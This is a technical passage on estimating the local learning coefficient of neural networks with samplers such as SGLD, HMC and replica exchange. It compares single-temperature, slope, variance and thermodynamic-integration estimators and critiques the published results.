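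The paper's formula also needs adjusting. It is for updates in which the step size multiplies the full gradient and the noise variance is twice the step size, so the paper's SGLD step size has to be halved before it is used in the formula. The definition of log π has the wrong sign and omits the localizing term.

When gradients are exact, a version with an accept-or-reject step works best in high dimensions. With a thousand equal directions, 90% acceptance corresponds to ηh ≈ 0.1 and a step-size bias of about 2.6%, but with a single direction, acceptance is still 92% when the bias is 33%.

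The accept-or-reject test can miss mini-batch noise entirely. If the code evaluates the loss and gradient at both points on the same mini-batch, the proposal follows the exact gradient of that mini-batch's loss, so the test rarely rejects it. In the benchmark's setting, a direction with ηh = 0.01 contributes about 36% too much because of gradient noise, yet its acceptance probability remains close to 1. A good acceptance rate therefore does not rule out the heating that affects mini-batch samplers.

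### Published estimates with corrected samplers

Lau and colleagues give the most direct comparison in an appendix, where they estimated the LLC of a small ReLU network with full-batch MALA and with SGLD. The network had ten inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units and ten outputs, or 850 parameters if every layer has biases. They drew its true parameters at random, generated the labels without noise and varied the size of the data set from 100 to 100,000. Both samplers used a step size of 10⁻⁵ and β = 1/log n, and SGLD used mini-batches of 32 with γ = 1. The estimates agreed at every size, and SGLD was much faster, especially on the large data sets.

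Lau and colleagues argue that the comparison favours MALA, which makes the agreement more encouraging. But noiseless labels make the task easier for SGLD. At the true parameter, the network fits every example exactly, so every single-example gradient is zero and there is no mini-batch noise, whereas noisy labels would leave some.

Both chains could also be too short, which would make both estimates too low by a similar amount. At a step size of 10⁻⁵ with γ = 1, a parameter that only the penalty constrains takes about 200,000 steps to relax, and directions with a very flat loss can be nearly as slow. The true LLC of this network is unknown, so the experiment supports using mini-batches at this step size but does not show that either estimate is correct.

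*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) used the No-U-Turn sampler on networks with 21 parameters to estimate λ from several temperatures. A separate experiment in the paper sampled either the last layer or the last two layers of a small network and measured how well the averaged predictions generalized. Sampling only the last layer often gave better results, even though sampling two layers comes closer to the full Bayesian prediction and should generalize better. The two-layer posterior has only 18 dimensions, but the paper suggests that the sampler may still have explored it poorly because it is singular. The paper does not test this explanation.

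Barajas-Solano (2026), in *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, applied the No-U-Turn sampler to a network trained to solve a heat equation by reducing the residual, the amount by which its output fails to satisfy the equation. He ran two chains for each estimate on a fixed set of 256 points and obtained a local learning coefficient of about 9.5 for every batch size, learning rate and random seed he tried. He reports that the network has 20,601 parameters, but a network with the two hidden layers of 50 units he describes would have 2,751.

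The consistency of these estimates is weak evidence about λ in the limit of small ε. With 256 points, nβ is only about 46. Barajas-Solano set the standard deviation of the residuals in his likelihood to 1, so an estimate of 9.5 means that the sampled networks' mean squared residual is on average about 0.4 higher than the trained network's. That difference is roughly 22,000 times the loss of the trained network shown in the paper, 1.9 × 10⁻⁵. At such a coarse scale, quite different minima could give the same estimate.

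When Barajas-Solano reduced the standard deviation to 0.01, the estimates were often negative, and he rejected that setting. He attributes negative values to a w* that is not a true minimum, which is plausible here because training used points other than the 256 in the estimate. An accept-or-reject step cannot correct for this, since the sampler is accurately drawing from a posterior that is not centred on a minimum.

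*Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) runs HMC at seven inverse temperatures from 0.25 to 2 on several singular models. It measures the singular fluctuation, which is computed from the posterior variance of each data point's log-likelihood. This is a different quantity from λ, so the results do not test LLC estimates.

Weighting samples is an alternative to rejecting them. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, estimate LLCs for individual attention heads and layers of the language model Pythia-1B. They draw 256 points from the localizing Gaussian, discard those that change the model's predictions too much, and weight the rest by e^(−nβK). This method needs no step size or burn-in, but it fails when a few points receive nearly all the weight. Only 55% of their combinations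 of component, checkpoint, temperature and Gaussian width passed their checks.

In the settings that passed, the estimate was almost exactly proportional to nβ. An estimate that has reached λ should stay constant as nβ changes, so these values measure average curvature rather than λ. To reach larger nβ, Ji and colleagues also draw exact samples from the quadratic approximation of the posterior, solving a linear system for each sample. They then estimate how much the quartic part of the loss changes the result.

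None of these experiments compares a corrected sampler's estimates with a known LLC. The networks that Hitchcock and Hoogland used for generic optima would suit such a test, because they have at most about 10,000 parameters. With 100,000 data points, a 50-step HMC trajectory reads 5 million examples, a fifth as many as one of the benchmark's mini-batch runs. A hundred trajectories would therefore read as many examples as 20 such runs. The test could help show whether the overestimates by RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD at generic optima come from the samplers or from the tempered posterior itself.

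## Estimating from several temperatures, or from the variance of the loss

Barajas-Solano's negative estimates probably came from the mean-loss formula, which can subtract too much when w* is not a minimum of the sampled loss. Two other methods avoid the subtraction by measuring either how the mean loss changes with temperature or how much the loss varies at one temperature. Both work well on small models. When λ is in the thousands, using several temperatures remains practical, but using the variance requires many more independent samples and a loss computed on nearly all the data.

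### Three estimators from one expansion

Watanabe proves that if β = β₀/log n for any positive constant β₀, then

E_β[nL_n(w)] = nL_n(w₀) + λ/β + U_n·√(λ/(2β)) + a remainder that stays bounded in probability.

Here E_β is the average over the tempered posterior, and w₀ minimizes the population loss. U_n is a random number that depends on the data set. It has mean zero and approaches a normal distribution as n grows. Its variance is below 1 if the model can represent the true distribution.

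The term nL_n(w₀) is the same at every temperature. A plot of the mean total loss against 1/β is therefore close to a straight line with slope λ, and one can estimate λ by fitting a line through several temperatures. With only two temperatures, the slope is

λ̂ = (E_β₁[nL_n] − E_β₂[nL_n]) / (1/β₁ − 1/β₂),

which Watanabe proves converges to λ.

He also shows how to get both averages from one chain. Each sample drawn at β₁ receives the weight exp(−(β₂ − β₁)nL_n(w)), and the weighted average of nL_n estimates its mean at β₂. This estimate becomes exact as the number of samples goes to infinity.

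Imai's variance estimator is the limit of the two-temperature formula as β₂ approaches β₁. Differentiating E_β[nL_n] with respect to β gives −Var_β(nL_n), and changing the variable from β to 1/β multiplies the derivative by −β². The slope at a single temperature is therefore

λ̂ = β²·Var_β(nL_n).

None of these formulas contains the loss at the centre. Watanabe gives a reason to prefer such formulas. In singular models, the value of nL_n at the best fit to the data is much further below nL_n(w₀) than in regular models, so he considers it a poor substitute for nL_n(w₀).

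### Errors that come from the data and the multiplicity

Longer chains cannot remove the error caused by U_n, but taking a slope reduces it. In the mean-loss estimator, this error is U_n·√(λβ/2). Using the slope between β and 2β reduces it to 59% of that size, and using the variance estimator reduces it to 50%.

For many losses the error vanishes to leading order. Near a minimum where K = w², random differences between L_n and L tilt the loss, raising it on one side and lowering it on the other, and these effects cancel on average. Near a minimum where K = w⁴, the differences raise or lower both sides together, so their effects don't cancel. Watanabe shows that the cancellation always occurs in reduced-rank regression, a deep linear network with two layers. Tests on that model therefore don't cover one source of error that other models can have.

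Estimating the coefficient from a slope does not cancel the error from the multiplicity m. The variance estimator underestimates the coefficient by about (m−1)/log²(nβ) more than the mean-loss estimator does. Imai's consistency proof differentiates Watanabe's expansion and gives too small a remainder when m exceeds 1. The correct remainder still vanishes after multiplication by β², so the proof's conclusion holds.

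### Results where λ is known

Watanabe tested the reweighted two-temperature formula on reduced-rank regression with six inputs, six outputs and a true matrix of rank 3. He generated 100 data sets of 500 points each and used β₁ = 1/log n and β₂ = 1.5/log n. For models of rank 1 to 6, the average estimates were 5.50, 9.93, 13.44, 14.69, 15.74 and 16.53. The exact values are 5.5, 10, 13.5, 15, 16 and 17.

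He attributes part of the shortfall to the multiplicity, which is 2 for ranks 4 and 6. At those ranks, the leading term predicts a shortfall of about 0.27, close to the 0.31 observed at rank 4. But the multiplicity is 1 at rank 5, and the estimate there is still 0.26 too low, which is four times its standard error. Other finite-sample effects must therefore contribute too.

Imai applied the variance estimator to the same kind of model, averaging over 100 simulated data sets for each entry. Exact values are in brackets:

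| Model rank | True rank 1 | True rank 2 | True rank 3 | True rank 4 | True rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 (5.5) | | | | |
| 2 | 7.91 (8) | 10.01 (10) | | | |
| 3 | 9.92 (10) | 11.75 (12) | 13.49 (13.5) | | |
| 4 | 11.75 (12) | 13.30 (13.5) | 14.79 (15) | 16.02 (16) | |
| 5 | 13.32 (13.5) | 14.65 (15) | 15.81 (16) | 16.79 (17) | 17.35 (17.5) |

Every estimate is within 2.5% of the exact value. When the model has a higher rank than the truth (the degenerate case), all the estimates are slightly low. The paper's text gives the size of each data set as 10,000, but the table's caption gives 2,000. This discrepancy matters little for judging the method, because the errors shrink only with log n.

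Imai compared the estimators with each other on a mixture of two normal distributions with unit variance, fitted to data from a single normal distribution. The exact λ is 0.75. He simulated 1,000 data sets at each sample size and sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, using β₁ = 1/log n unless the table gives another value:

| Estimator | Mean (s.d.), n = 50 | Mean (s.d.), n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
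| Variance | 0.835 (0.138) | 0.764 (0.139) |
| Variance at β = 1 | 0.866 (0.205) | 0.786 (0.272) |
| Two runs, β₂ = 1.1β₁ | 0.841 (1.023) | 0.798 (0.887) |
| Two runs, β₂ = 2β₁ | 0.863 (0.154) | 0.777 (0.137) |
| Two runs, β₂ = 11β₁ | 0.877 (0.109) | 0.778 (0.088) |
| One run reweighted, β₂ = 1.1β₁ | 1.544 (0.951) | 1.430 (0.833) |
| One run reweighted, β₂ = 2β₁ | 1.148 (0.151) | 1.026 (0.131) |
| One run reweighted, β₂ = 11β₁ | 0.927 (0.117) | 0.821 (0.098) |

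At n = 1,000, the variance estimator has the smallest bias and needs only one run. Averaging it over 100 data sets reduced the standard deviation to 0.013 but left the mean at 0.763. This averaging requires fresh data from a known distribution, which someone studying a trained network usually does not have.

Two runs at nearly equal temperatures give very noisy estimates, because the formula divides a small difference between two averages by another small number. Setting β₂ = 11β₁ gave the least scatter. But at n = 1,000, β₂ is then about 1.6, well above the small values at which data noise is harmless.

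Imai's explanation that the approximation causes the high reweighted estimates does not fit his algebra. As β₂ approaches β₁, the reweighted formula applied to one set of samples becomes the variance estimator on those samples. At β₂ = 1.1β₁ it should therefore give about 0.76, but the table lists 1.430. The standard deviation of 0.833 is also close to that of two separate runs. Those rows probably contain a calculation error, and Watanabe's results show no such upward bias.

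### Slopes for small ReLU networks

*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* used a slope to estimate λ for networks with two inputs and five hidden units. The true function was a network of the same kind in which three, four or five units were active. For each training set of 1,000 points, the procedure was:

1. Choose five inverse temperatures centred on 1/log(20,000), or about 0.10.
2. At each one, run the No-U-Turn sampler, discard 1,000 steps and average nL_n over the next 20,000 samples.
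3. Fit a line to the five averages against 1/β by generalized least squares, which can allow for the larger scatter at small β.
4. Average the slopes over the training sets.

The figure of 20,000 matches the number of posterior samples, but the theory uses the size of the data set. This mismatch is harmless in principle, because Watanabe's expansion allows any constant β₀.

The estimates of λ for ReLU networks were 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555 for three, four and five active units. Networks with a smooth activation function gave almost the same numbers. The points lay close to a straight line, with R² between 0.979 and 0.993. No exact λ is available for comparison. With five active units, the true parameters form a surface of dimension 5 in a space of dimension 21, so a loss that is quadratic in the other 16 directions would have λ = 8. The estimate is much lower, so the paper concludes that the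 loss is not quadratic near the true parameters.

A rough calculation suggests that the sampler was instead exploring networks with a nearly constant output. The labels had noise of variance 1, while the true function, with three active units, has a variance of only about 0.06 over the inputs. The best constant therefore has an excess loss of about 0.03, and nβK is about 3, so the posterior density is about 20 times lower for the best constant than for the true function. But nearly constant networks have enough extra prior probability to outweigh this. The prior gives every weight a standard deviation of 50, and under it all five hidden units are inactive on the whole input region with a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Reproducing the true function is far less likely, because it requires ten or more combinations of weights to fall within narrow ranges.

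When every hidden unit is inactive, the loss depends only on the output bias and is quadratic in it, so the slope is 1/2. This is close to all the published estimates. The fits would be straight whether or not this explanation is correct, so their straightness does not count against it.

If this is right, the example shows a drawback of dropping the reference loss. A constant offset doesn't change the slope, so the slope can't reveal that the samples surround a worse solution than the intended one. The mean-loss estimator would have returned about 3.5 here. The intercept of the fitted line would also have revealed the problem, because it estimates the total loss at the minimum that the samples surround and would have been about 30 above nL_n(w₀).

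### How the scatter grows with λ

Imai's comparison has λ = 0.75, and its ranking does not carry over to networks. If nβK follows the Gamma(λ, 1) distribution, the standard errors with R independent samples at each temperature are:

| Estimator | Standard error | λ = 0.75, R = 1,000 | λ = 1,000, R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-loss | √(λ/R) | 0.027 | 1.0 |
| Slope between β and 2β | √(5λ/R) | 0.061 | 2.2 |
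| Variance | √((2λ² + 6λ)/R) | 0.075 | 45 |

The slope and variance estimates have similar standard errors at λ = 0.75, as Imai found. The formulas also explain the effect of spacing in his table. They predict that estimates from two runs scatter 6.7 times as much with β₂ = 1.1β₁ as with β₂ = 2β₁, and he observed a ratio of 6.5.

At λ = 1,000, the variance estimator is 20 times less precise than the slope. With R independent samples, its relative error is about √(2/R) for any large λ, whereas the relative errors of the mean-loss and slope estimators shrink as λ grows. With 1,000 independent samples, the variance estimator's error is 4.5%, which may be acceptable. But successive steps of a Langevin chain are strongly correlated, so 50,000 steps may contain only a few dozen independent samples. With 50 independent samples and λ = 1,000, the relative error is 20% for the variance, 1% for the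 slope and 0.4% for the mean loss.

Reweighting one chain also fails at large λ. At λ = 1,000, nβK averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of 32 in samples drawn at β, but it would be near 500 in samples drawn at 2β. None of the samples drawn at β comes close to 500, so the weighted average depends almost entirely on the sample with the lowest loss. With 1,000 independent samples, the reweighted formula would estimate λ as about 200 instead of 1,000. For the effective sample size to be half the number of samples, β₂ must be within about 2.6% of β₁, and at that spacing the estimator is nearly the same as the variance estimator. Watanabe's test avoided this failure because λ was at most 17 and β₂ was only 1.5 times β₁, but at λ = 17 his 2,000 samples still had an effective sample size of only about 270 after reweighting.

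For a large network, the remaining option is to run separate chains at clearly different temperatures. A temperature ratio of two is a reasonable start. A ratio of four reduces the standard error from 2.2 to 1.4 times that of the mean-loss estimator, but requires the power law to hold over a wider range of losses.

### Step sizes at different temperatures

Errors in the sampler affect the three estimators differently. Sampling at a temperature that is too high by a factor T multiplies the mean-loss estimate by T and the variance estimate by T², because the variance depends on the square of the loss. In the earlier SGLD example, gradient noise made the mean-loss estimate 36% too high (T = 1.36), so the variance estimate would be 86% too high.

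The slope depends on how T changes between the two temperatures. The sampler multiplies the mini-batch gradient by nβ, so with the same step size at β and 2β, gradient noise heats the second chain four times as strongly. T is then 1.36 at β and 2.45 at 2β, and the slope is 72% too low.

Halving the step size at 2β solves this for a quadratic loss. Gradient noise then adds the same amount to the mean of nL_n at both temperatures, so it does not bias the slope. The error from finite steps does remain in the slope, because it depends on η·nβ and is therefore the same proportion in both chains. A step size inversely proportional to β is still a much better default than a fixed one, but it does not correct for chains that are too short. If both chains reach only 70% of their equilibrium excess loss, the slope is also 30% too low.

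### Mini-batch losses inflate the variance

Recording the mini-batch loss at each step is a common shortcut that works for estimating an average, because the mini-batch errors have mean zero. But it inflates the variance, since the variance of the recorded losses equals the variance of L_n plus the variance of the mini-batch error. The estimator multiplies both terms by (nβ)².

In the deep linear benchmark, label noise alone would add about 1.3 × 10⁸ to the variance estimate for a network of width 100. Subtracting the loss at w* on the same mini-batch removes most of this. But for a quadratic loss whose single-example gradients have covariance equal to the Hessian, the remaining error still contributes 290 times as much as the true variance.

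Subtracting the loss at w* also helps when estimating a slope from two temperatures, even if w* is not a minimum. That loss has the same average at both temperatures, so it cancels, and the subtraction only reduces the noise.

A correction for the inflation comes from Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*. At each retained sample, the method computes the loss on N independent mini-batches, which must be separate from those that drive the chain. The spread within each group of N measures the mini-batch error directly. The corrected estimator is

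(nβ)²·[variance of the group means − average within-group variance/N].

Cai proves that this estimator is unbiased for the variance of the noiseless loss over the samples actually visited. It does not correct the heating caused by noisy gradients, and it can be negative.

Cai first tested the method on K = u² and K = u²v², which both have λ = 0.5, using nβ = 10,000, exact gradients and artificial noise in the recorded losses. With 64 evaluations per sample, the noise adds 6.25 to the variance estimator. Correction reduced the estimate from 6.83 to 0.58 for u², and from 6.68 to 0.43 for u²v². For u², the finite step size explains most of the excess over 0.5, since an exact calculation for that chain gives 0.554. For u²v², a perfect sampler would give 0.42 at this temperature. Cai also tried a mean-loss estimate that used the lowest recorded loss as its reference. It gave about 11 for both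 models, because the lowest of many noisy values lies well below the true minimum.

The second test followed five small networks as they learned to classify handwritten digits. The table shows averages over the five:

| Epoch | Mean-loss estimate | Uncorrected variance | Corrected variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 559 | 228 |

Mini-batch noise made up between 55% and 78% of the uncorrected variance at these epochs. From epoch 40 to epoch 100, the uncorrected estimate fell in all five networks, while the corrected estimate rose, as the mean-loss estimate did. An uncorrected variance curve is therefore unreliable for following training, even for judging whether the coefficient is rising or falling.

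The corrected values are probably not accurate LLCs. Under the Gamma law, the mean-loss and variance estimates should agree, but they differ by 40% at epoch 40 and 64% at epoch 100. The localizing term lowers the variance more than the mean, which may explain part of the gap. At epoch 1, the variance estimate is positive only because a variance cannot be negative, and the checkpoint is far from a minimum. Cai therefore presents the method as a diagnostic for a chosen localization strength and does not claim to estimate λ at such checkpoints.

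Even this correction would be inadequate with the benchmark's settings. It would have to subtract one quantity from another when each is more than a hundred times λ, and with two mini-batches per sample and 1,000 independent samples, the standard error would be several times λ. Computing the loss on the full data set for each retained sample removes the noise, but for 1,000 samples it takes 1,000 passes through the data, compared with 25 for a full mini-batch run.

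### Extrapolating to zero temperature

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) studies grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. It estimates the LLC at several temperatures, plots the estimates against 1/log(nβ), fits a line to them, and takes the intercept as the final value.

To leading order, the estimate is λ − (m−1)/log(nβ), where the second term is the error due to multiplicity. Plotting estimates against 1/log(nβ) therefore gives an approximately straight line with intercept λ. For K = w₁²w₂² on the square, a perfect sampler gives 0.387, 0.411 and 0.426 at nβ = 10³, 10⁴ and 10⁵. The line fitted to these values has intercept 0.483, much closer to the true 0.5 than any of the three estimates.

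The extrapolation also magnifies random errors. With these three temperatures, the intercept has 2.8 times the standard error of a single estimate and about five times that of their average. In a large network, the multiplicity shifts the estimate by only a unit or so, and correcting that shift is not worth the added random error. Other errors also change with temperature, and the fitted line carries them into the intercept. For example, the paper warns that the sampler can leave the basin when nβ is too small.

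A plot of the mean loss against 1/β needs no such extrapolation and can show that no single-temperature estimate has reached λ. When estimates grow in proportion to nβ, as Ji and colleagues' did, the mean excess loss is nearly the same at every temperature, so its slope against 1/β is close to zero.

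## Thermodynamic integration and power posteriors

Chains at several temperatures also give the free energy if their mean losses are integrated over β instead of fitted with a line. Statisticians use this method, called thermodynamic integration, to compare models. The full free energy contains a constant that distorts the LLC estimate even with a million data points. Integrating between two nonzero values of β removes the constant and leaves an average of ordinary mean-loss estimates.

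### The integration identity

Let Z(β) be the normalizing constant of the tempered posterior,

Z(β) = ∫ prior(w)·exp(−nβL_n(w)) dw,

and let F(β) = −log Z(β) be the free energy. Differentiating the exponential brings down a factor of −nL_n, so

F′(β) = (1/Z(β))·∫ nL_n(w)·prior(w)·exp(−nβL_n(w)) dw = E_β[nL_n].

At β = 0 the integrand is just the prior, which integrates to 1, so F(0) = 0. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives

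F(1) = ∫₀¹ E_β[nL_n] dβ.

Thermodynamic integration turns a normalizing constant in a space of any dimension into a one-dimensional integral of averages that a sampler can estimate. For a local version, the prior is the localizing term, a normalized Gaussian with variance 1/γ in each direction. Statisticians call Z(1) the evidence for a model, so the log evidence is −F(1).

Friel and Pettitt turned the identity into a practical statistical method in 2008 and called the tempered posteriors power posteriors. *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020) classifies their method as a special case of path sampling, which integrates along any continuous path between two distributions. The procedure is:

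1. Choose a ladder of inverse temperatures 0 = β₀ < β₁ < … < β_J = 1.
2. Sample the tempered posterior at each rung and average nL_n.
3. Estimate the integral with the trapezium rule, by adding up (β_j − β_(j−1)) times the mean of the two neighbouring averages.

### Why the ladder is dense near zero

For one quadratic direction of unit curvature, K = w²/2, with n = 10⁶ and γ = 100, the mean of nK is n/(2(nβ + γ)). This falls from 5,000 at β = 0 to 0.5 at β = 1. Its integral over β is 4.6, and half of that comes from β below 0.01. The trapezium rule with 50 equal intervals greatly overestimates the integral, because the first trapezium alone has an area of about 50.

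Friel and Pettitt recommend β_j = (j/J)⁵, which puts most rungs close to zero. In this example, 50 intervals spaced that way overestimate the integral by only about 1%. The mean log-likelihood can rise far more steeply in real models. *Improving power posterior estimation of statistical evidence* (Friel, Hurn and Wyse, 2012) fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the velocities of 82 galaxies. The mean log-likelihood was around −430,000 at β = 0, while the log evidence was about −229. *Estimating the evidence* (2011), a review of such methods, suggests that having to choose a ladder could count as a weakness of power posteriors.

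The trapezium rule usually overestimates F because straight lines between the rungs lie above a curve that sags between them. Friel, Hurn and Wyse correct this with the variance of nL_n, which is minus the slope of the curve. In the present notation, they add

(β_j − β_(j−1))²/12 × (Var_(β_j)[nL_n] − Var_(β_(j−1))[nL_n])

for each interval. The term is normally negative, since the variance is larger at the smaller β.

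They tested the correction on a regression that predicts the strength of 42 timber specimens, where the exact evidence is known. Over 100 repeats with the fifth-power ladder, it reduced the average error in the log evidence from −0.66 to 0.10 with ten intervals, and from −0.16 to 0.004 with twenty. Computing time rose by less than 1%.

Friel, Hurn and Wyse also use the samples to choose where to put the rungs. They start with the curve's height and slope at β = 0 and β = 1 and place the next rung where the two tangents cross. They then keep splitting the interval whose area is most uncertain. The mean loss never rises with β, so rectangles at the heights of an interval's two ends bound its area from above and below. For the three-component galaxy model, 200 rungs gave bounds of −229.9 and −227.9 on the log evidence. These bounds account for the error from using finitely many rungs, but not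 for random error or poor convergence.

### The constant in the free energy

The idealized estimator of Lau and colleagues subtracts nL_n(w*) from F(1) and divides by log n. The remainder in the free-energy expansion stays bounded, so the estimator's error shrinks only as 1/log n. For a loss without data noise, *Algebraic Geometrical Analysis of Metropolis Algorithm* (Nagata and Mototake, 2024) gives the leading part of this remainder as the logarithm of the product of Γ(λ) and a factor that depends on the loss and the prior. Neither Γ(λ) nor that factor need be close to 1.

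In the quadratic example, F(1) − nL_n(w*) is ½ log(1 + n/γ) = 4.61. Dividing by log n = 13.8 gives 0.33, although λ = 0.5 and the calculation has no sampling or integration error. Getting to 0.49 would take about 10¹⁰⁰ data points. If the code leaves the Gaussian penalty unnormalized, the same calculation gives 0.43, so the estimate also depends on a normalization convention unrelated to the loss.

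Setting γ = 1 gives 0.50 only because the curvature is also 1; with a curvature of 100, it gives 0.67. This dependence on curvature is a serious problem when comparing checkpoints. With γ = 100 and 2,000 quadratic directions, the estimate rises from 667 to 1,000 if training increases the curvature from 1 to 100, even though λ is 1,000 at every curvature.

### Integrating between two temperatures

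The constant is the same at every temperature where the power law holds, so taking a difference removes it. Let G(β) = F(β) − nβL_n(w*), and let λ̂(β) be the mean-loss estimate at inverse temperature β. Then

G′(β) = E_β[nL_n] − nL_n(w*) = λ̂(β)/β.

Since dβ/β is the same as d(log β), integrating from β₁ to β₂ gives

(G(β₂) − G(β₁))/log(β₂/β₁) = the average of λ̂(β) over log β.

In the quadratic example, the range from β₁ = 1/log n to β₂ = 1 gives 0.4998. The normalization of the penalty cancels too.

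Because this version starts the integral at β₁ > 0, it also avoids the most troublesome part of the ladder, β = 0. There the sampling distribution depends only on the localizing term. For a network with ten million parameters and γ = 100, the samples lie at a distance of about 316 from w*, where the loss has little to do with the minimum under study.

By the same formula, it is better to integrate over log β than over β. Under the power law, the integrand is λ/β as a function of β but constant as a function of log β, so the trapezium rule in log β is exact. Between β and 2β, a single trapezium in β overestimates the integral by 8%, or underestimates it by 0.8% with the variance correction. One can therefore space the rungs geometrically, compute λ̂ at each, and average the estimates with half weight at the two ends. The standard deviation of nβK is √λ at every temperature, so every rung needs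 the same number of samples.

For a given total number of independent samples, this average is about as precise as a mean-loss estimate at one temperature. It avoids the extra random error of a slope estimate but still depends on the reference loss. If L_n(w*) is wrong by δ, the average is wrong by nδ(β₂ − β₁)/log(β₂/β₁), which lies between the errors at β₁ and β₂.

Averaging over temperatures does not reduce the data noise much either, because the same random number U_n affects the estimate at every temperature. Averaging from half to twice the usual β gives about the same error as using the usual β alone. Averaging from 1/log n to 1 would roughly double the error for a million data points, if Watanabe's leading term still holds up to β = 1. A narrow range around 1/log n is safer.

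The multiplicity also still affects the estimate. For K = w₁²w₂² on the square with n = 10⁶, the average over inverse temperatures from 1/log n to 1 is 0.43. This is much better than the 0.36 from the full free energy, but hardly different from the 0.42 from a single temperature.

### Tests of the single-temperature criterion

Watanabe's WBIC estimates F(1) by the mean of nL_n at β = 1/log n. By the mean value theorem, this mean equals F(1) exactly at some β between 0 and 1, and Watanabe proved that this β approaches 1/log n as n grows. *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Friel, McKeone and colleagues, 2015) tested how well the approximation works on finite data sets.

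They first compared idealized versions of the two methods on the mean of a normal distribution. The best single temperature, if it were known, would give less random error than the best possible thermodynamic integration. With 10,000 data points, the difference is orders of magnitude in some cases. Thermodynamic integration does worse partly because it has to average over the prior at β = 0.

In practice one does not know the best temperature, and 1/log n often gave a biased result. The table shows log evidence for the timber regression and for a logistic regression on diabetes in 532 women, both with weak priors. Each estimate is an average over 20 runs:

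| Model | Reference value | Power posteriors | WBIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timber, density | −310.13 (exact) | Not listed | −308.34 |
| Timber, adjusted density | −301.70 (exact) | Not listed | −299.84 |
| Diabetes, four predictors | −257.26 (Laplace approximation) | −260.91 | −251.49 |
| Diabetes, five predictors | −259.89 (Laplace approximation) | −264.06 | −253.49 |

WBIC overestimated the evidence in all four cases. On the diabetes data, power posteriors took about 11 times as long as WBIC and also had an error, probably because the temperature ladder was coarse. In the 2012 experiments on the same models, an uncorrected ladder with ten intervals gave errors of −3.68 and −4.17, which almost exactly match the shortfalls in the table.

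With more informative priors, both methods gave −244.34 and −242.96 on the diabetes data, which agreed with the Laplace approximation. Friel, McKeone and colleagues also simulated 50 data sets from a mixture of three normal distributions and used 40 temperatures for the power posteriors. WBIC again tended to give higher estimates of the evidence. The three components were well separated, so if the fitted model also had three, the simulation was not a hard test of degeneracy.

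The mean-loss estimator can still measure λ correctly when the criterion misses the constant in the free energy, as it does in these results. In the quadratic example, F(1) − nL_n(w*) is 4.6, 6.9 and 9.2 for γ = 100, 1 and 0.01. The criterion gives 6.9 each time, so it underestimates the evidence under the tight prior (γ = 100) and overestimates it under the vague one (γ = 0.01). The mean-loss estimate from the same samples is 0.50 in all three cases. An LLC estimate should exclude the constant.

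### Stepping-stone sampling

Stepping-stone sampling gets the free energy from the same chains without a trapezium rule. It estimates the ratio of normalizing constants at neighbouring rungs from samples at the lower β:

Z(β_(j+1))/Z(β_j) = E_(β_j)[exp(−(β_(j+1) − β_j)·nL_n)].

Multiplying the ratios gives Z(1). With independent samples at each rung, the estimate of Z(1) is unbiased, although its logarithm is slightly biased. According to *Make the most of your samples*, a paper on models of DNA evolution, Xie and colleagues introduced the method and found that path sampling needed more rungs to overcome its additional bias.

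Friel, Hurn and Wyse ran 100,000 iterations per rung on the four-predictor diabetes model. With ten intervals, the root-mean-square error was 0.08 for stepping stones on the fifth-power ladder and 0.73 for corrected power posteriors on an adaptive ladder. With 50 intervals, the errors were 0.045 and 0.040 respectively, so stepping stones no longer had an advantage.

Stepping stones were also more sensitive to chains that had not converged. With 10,000 iterations and 100 adaptively placed intervals, they overestimated the log evidence by 0.098, even though the traces showed no visible problem. Chains ten times as long reduced the error to 0.021.

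The exponential in stepping stones is a disadvantage for a large network, for the same reason that reweighting one chain fails. At λ = 1,000, the same 2.6% limit on the spacing means that doubling β takes 27 steps, while averaging λ̂ over log β needs only the two endpoints if the power law holds. Stepping stones also need the loss on the full data set, as an accept-or-reject test does.

### Replica exchange

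Running several temperatures at once allows the chains to help each other explore. Hukushima and Nemoto (1996), in *Exchange Monte Carlo Method and Application to Spin Glass Simulations*, proposed this for physical systems that relax very slowly. The method, also called parallel tempering, occasionally offers to swap the positions of two chains. If the chain at β₁ is at w₁ and the chain at β₂ is at w₂, it accepts the swap with probability

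min{1, exp[(β₂ − β₁)·n(L_n(w₂) − L_n(w₁))]}.

If β₂ is larger and w₂ has the higher loss, the swap is always accepted, since it moves the lower-loss point to the chain that favours low loss more strongly. Otherwise, it is accepted with a probability that keeps every chain's target distribution unchanged. The localizing term cancels if all chains use the same γ and w*.

The distance between temperatures determines how often swaps succeed. Nagata and Watanabe (2006), in *On Relation between Exchange Ratio and Kullback Divergence in Exchange Monte Carlo*, derived the swap rate in the large-sample limit for arbitrary distributions, including singular ones. Under a pure power law it depends only on λ and the ratio R = β₂/β₁. One can obtain the formula from Predescu, Predescu and Ciobanu, in *The incomplete beta function law for parallel tempering sampling of classical canonical systems*, who calculated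 the rate for a d-dimensional quadratic energy. The density of that energy is proportional to t^(d/2−1), so replacing d/2 with λ gives

swap rate = (2/B(λ, λ))·∫₀^(1/(1+R)) θ^(λ−1)·(1−θ)^(λ−1) dθ,

where B is Euler's beta function. For λ = 1 this is simply 2/(1 + R). Predescu and colleagues recommend a rate of at least 50%, which requires the following ladders to cover the range from β = 1/log n to 1 with n = 10⁶:

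| λ | Largest ratio β₂/β₁ | Number of chains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.36 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1.03 | About 90 |
| 100,000 | 1.003 | About 870 |

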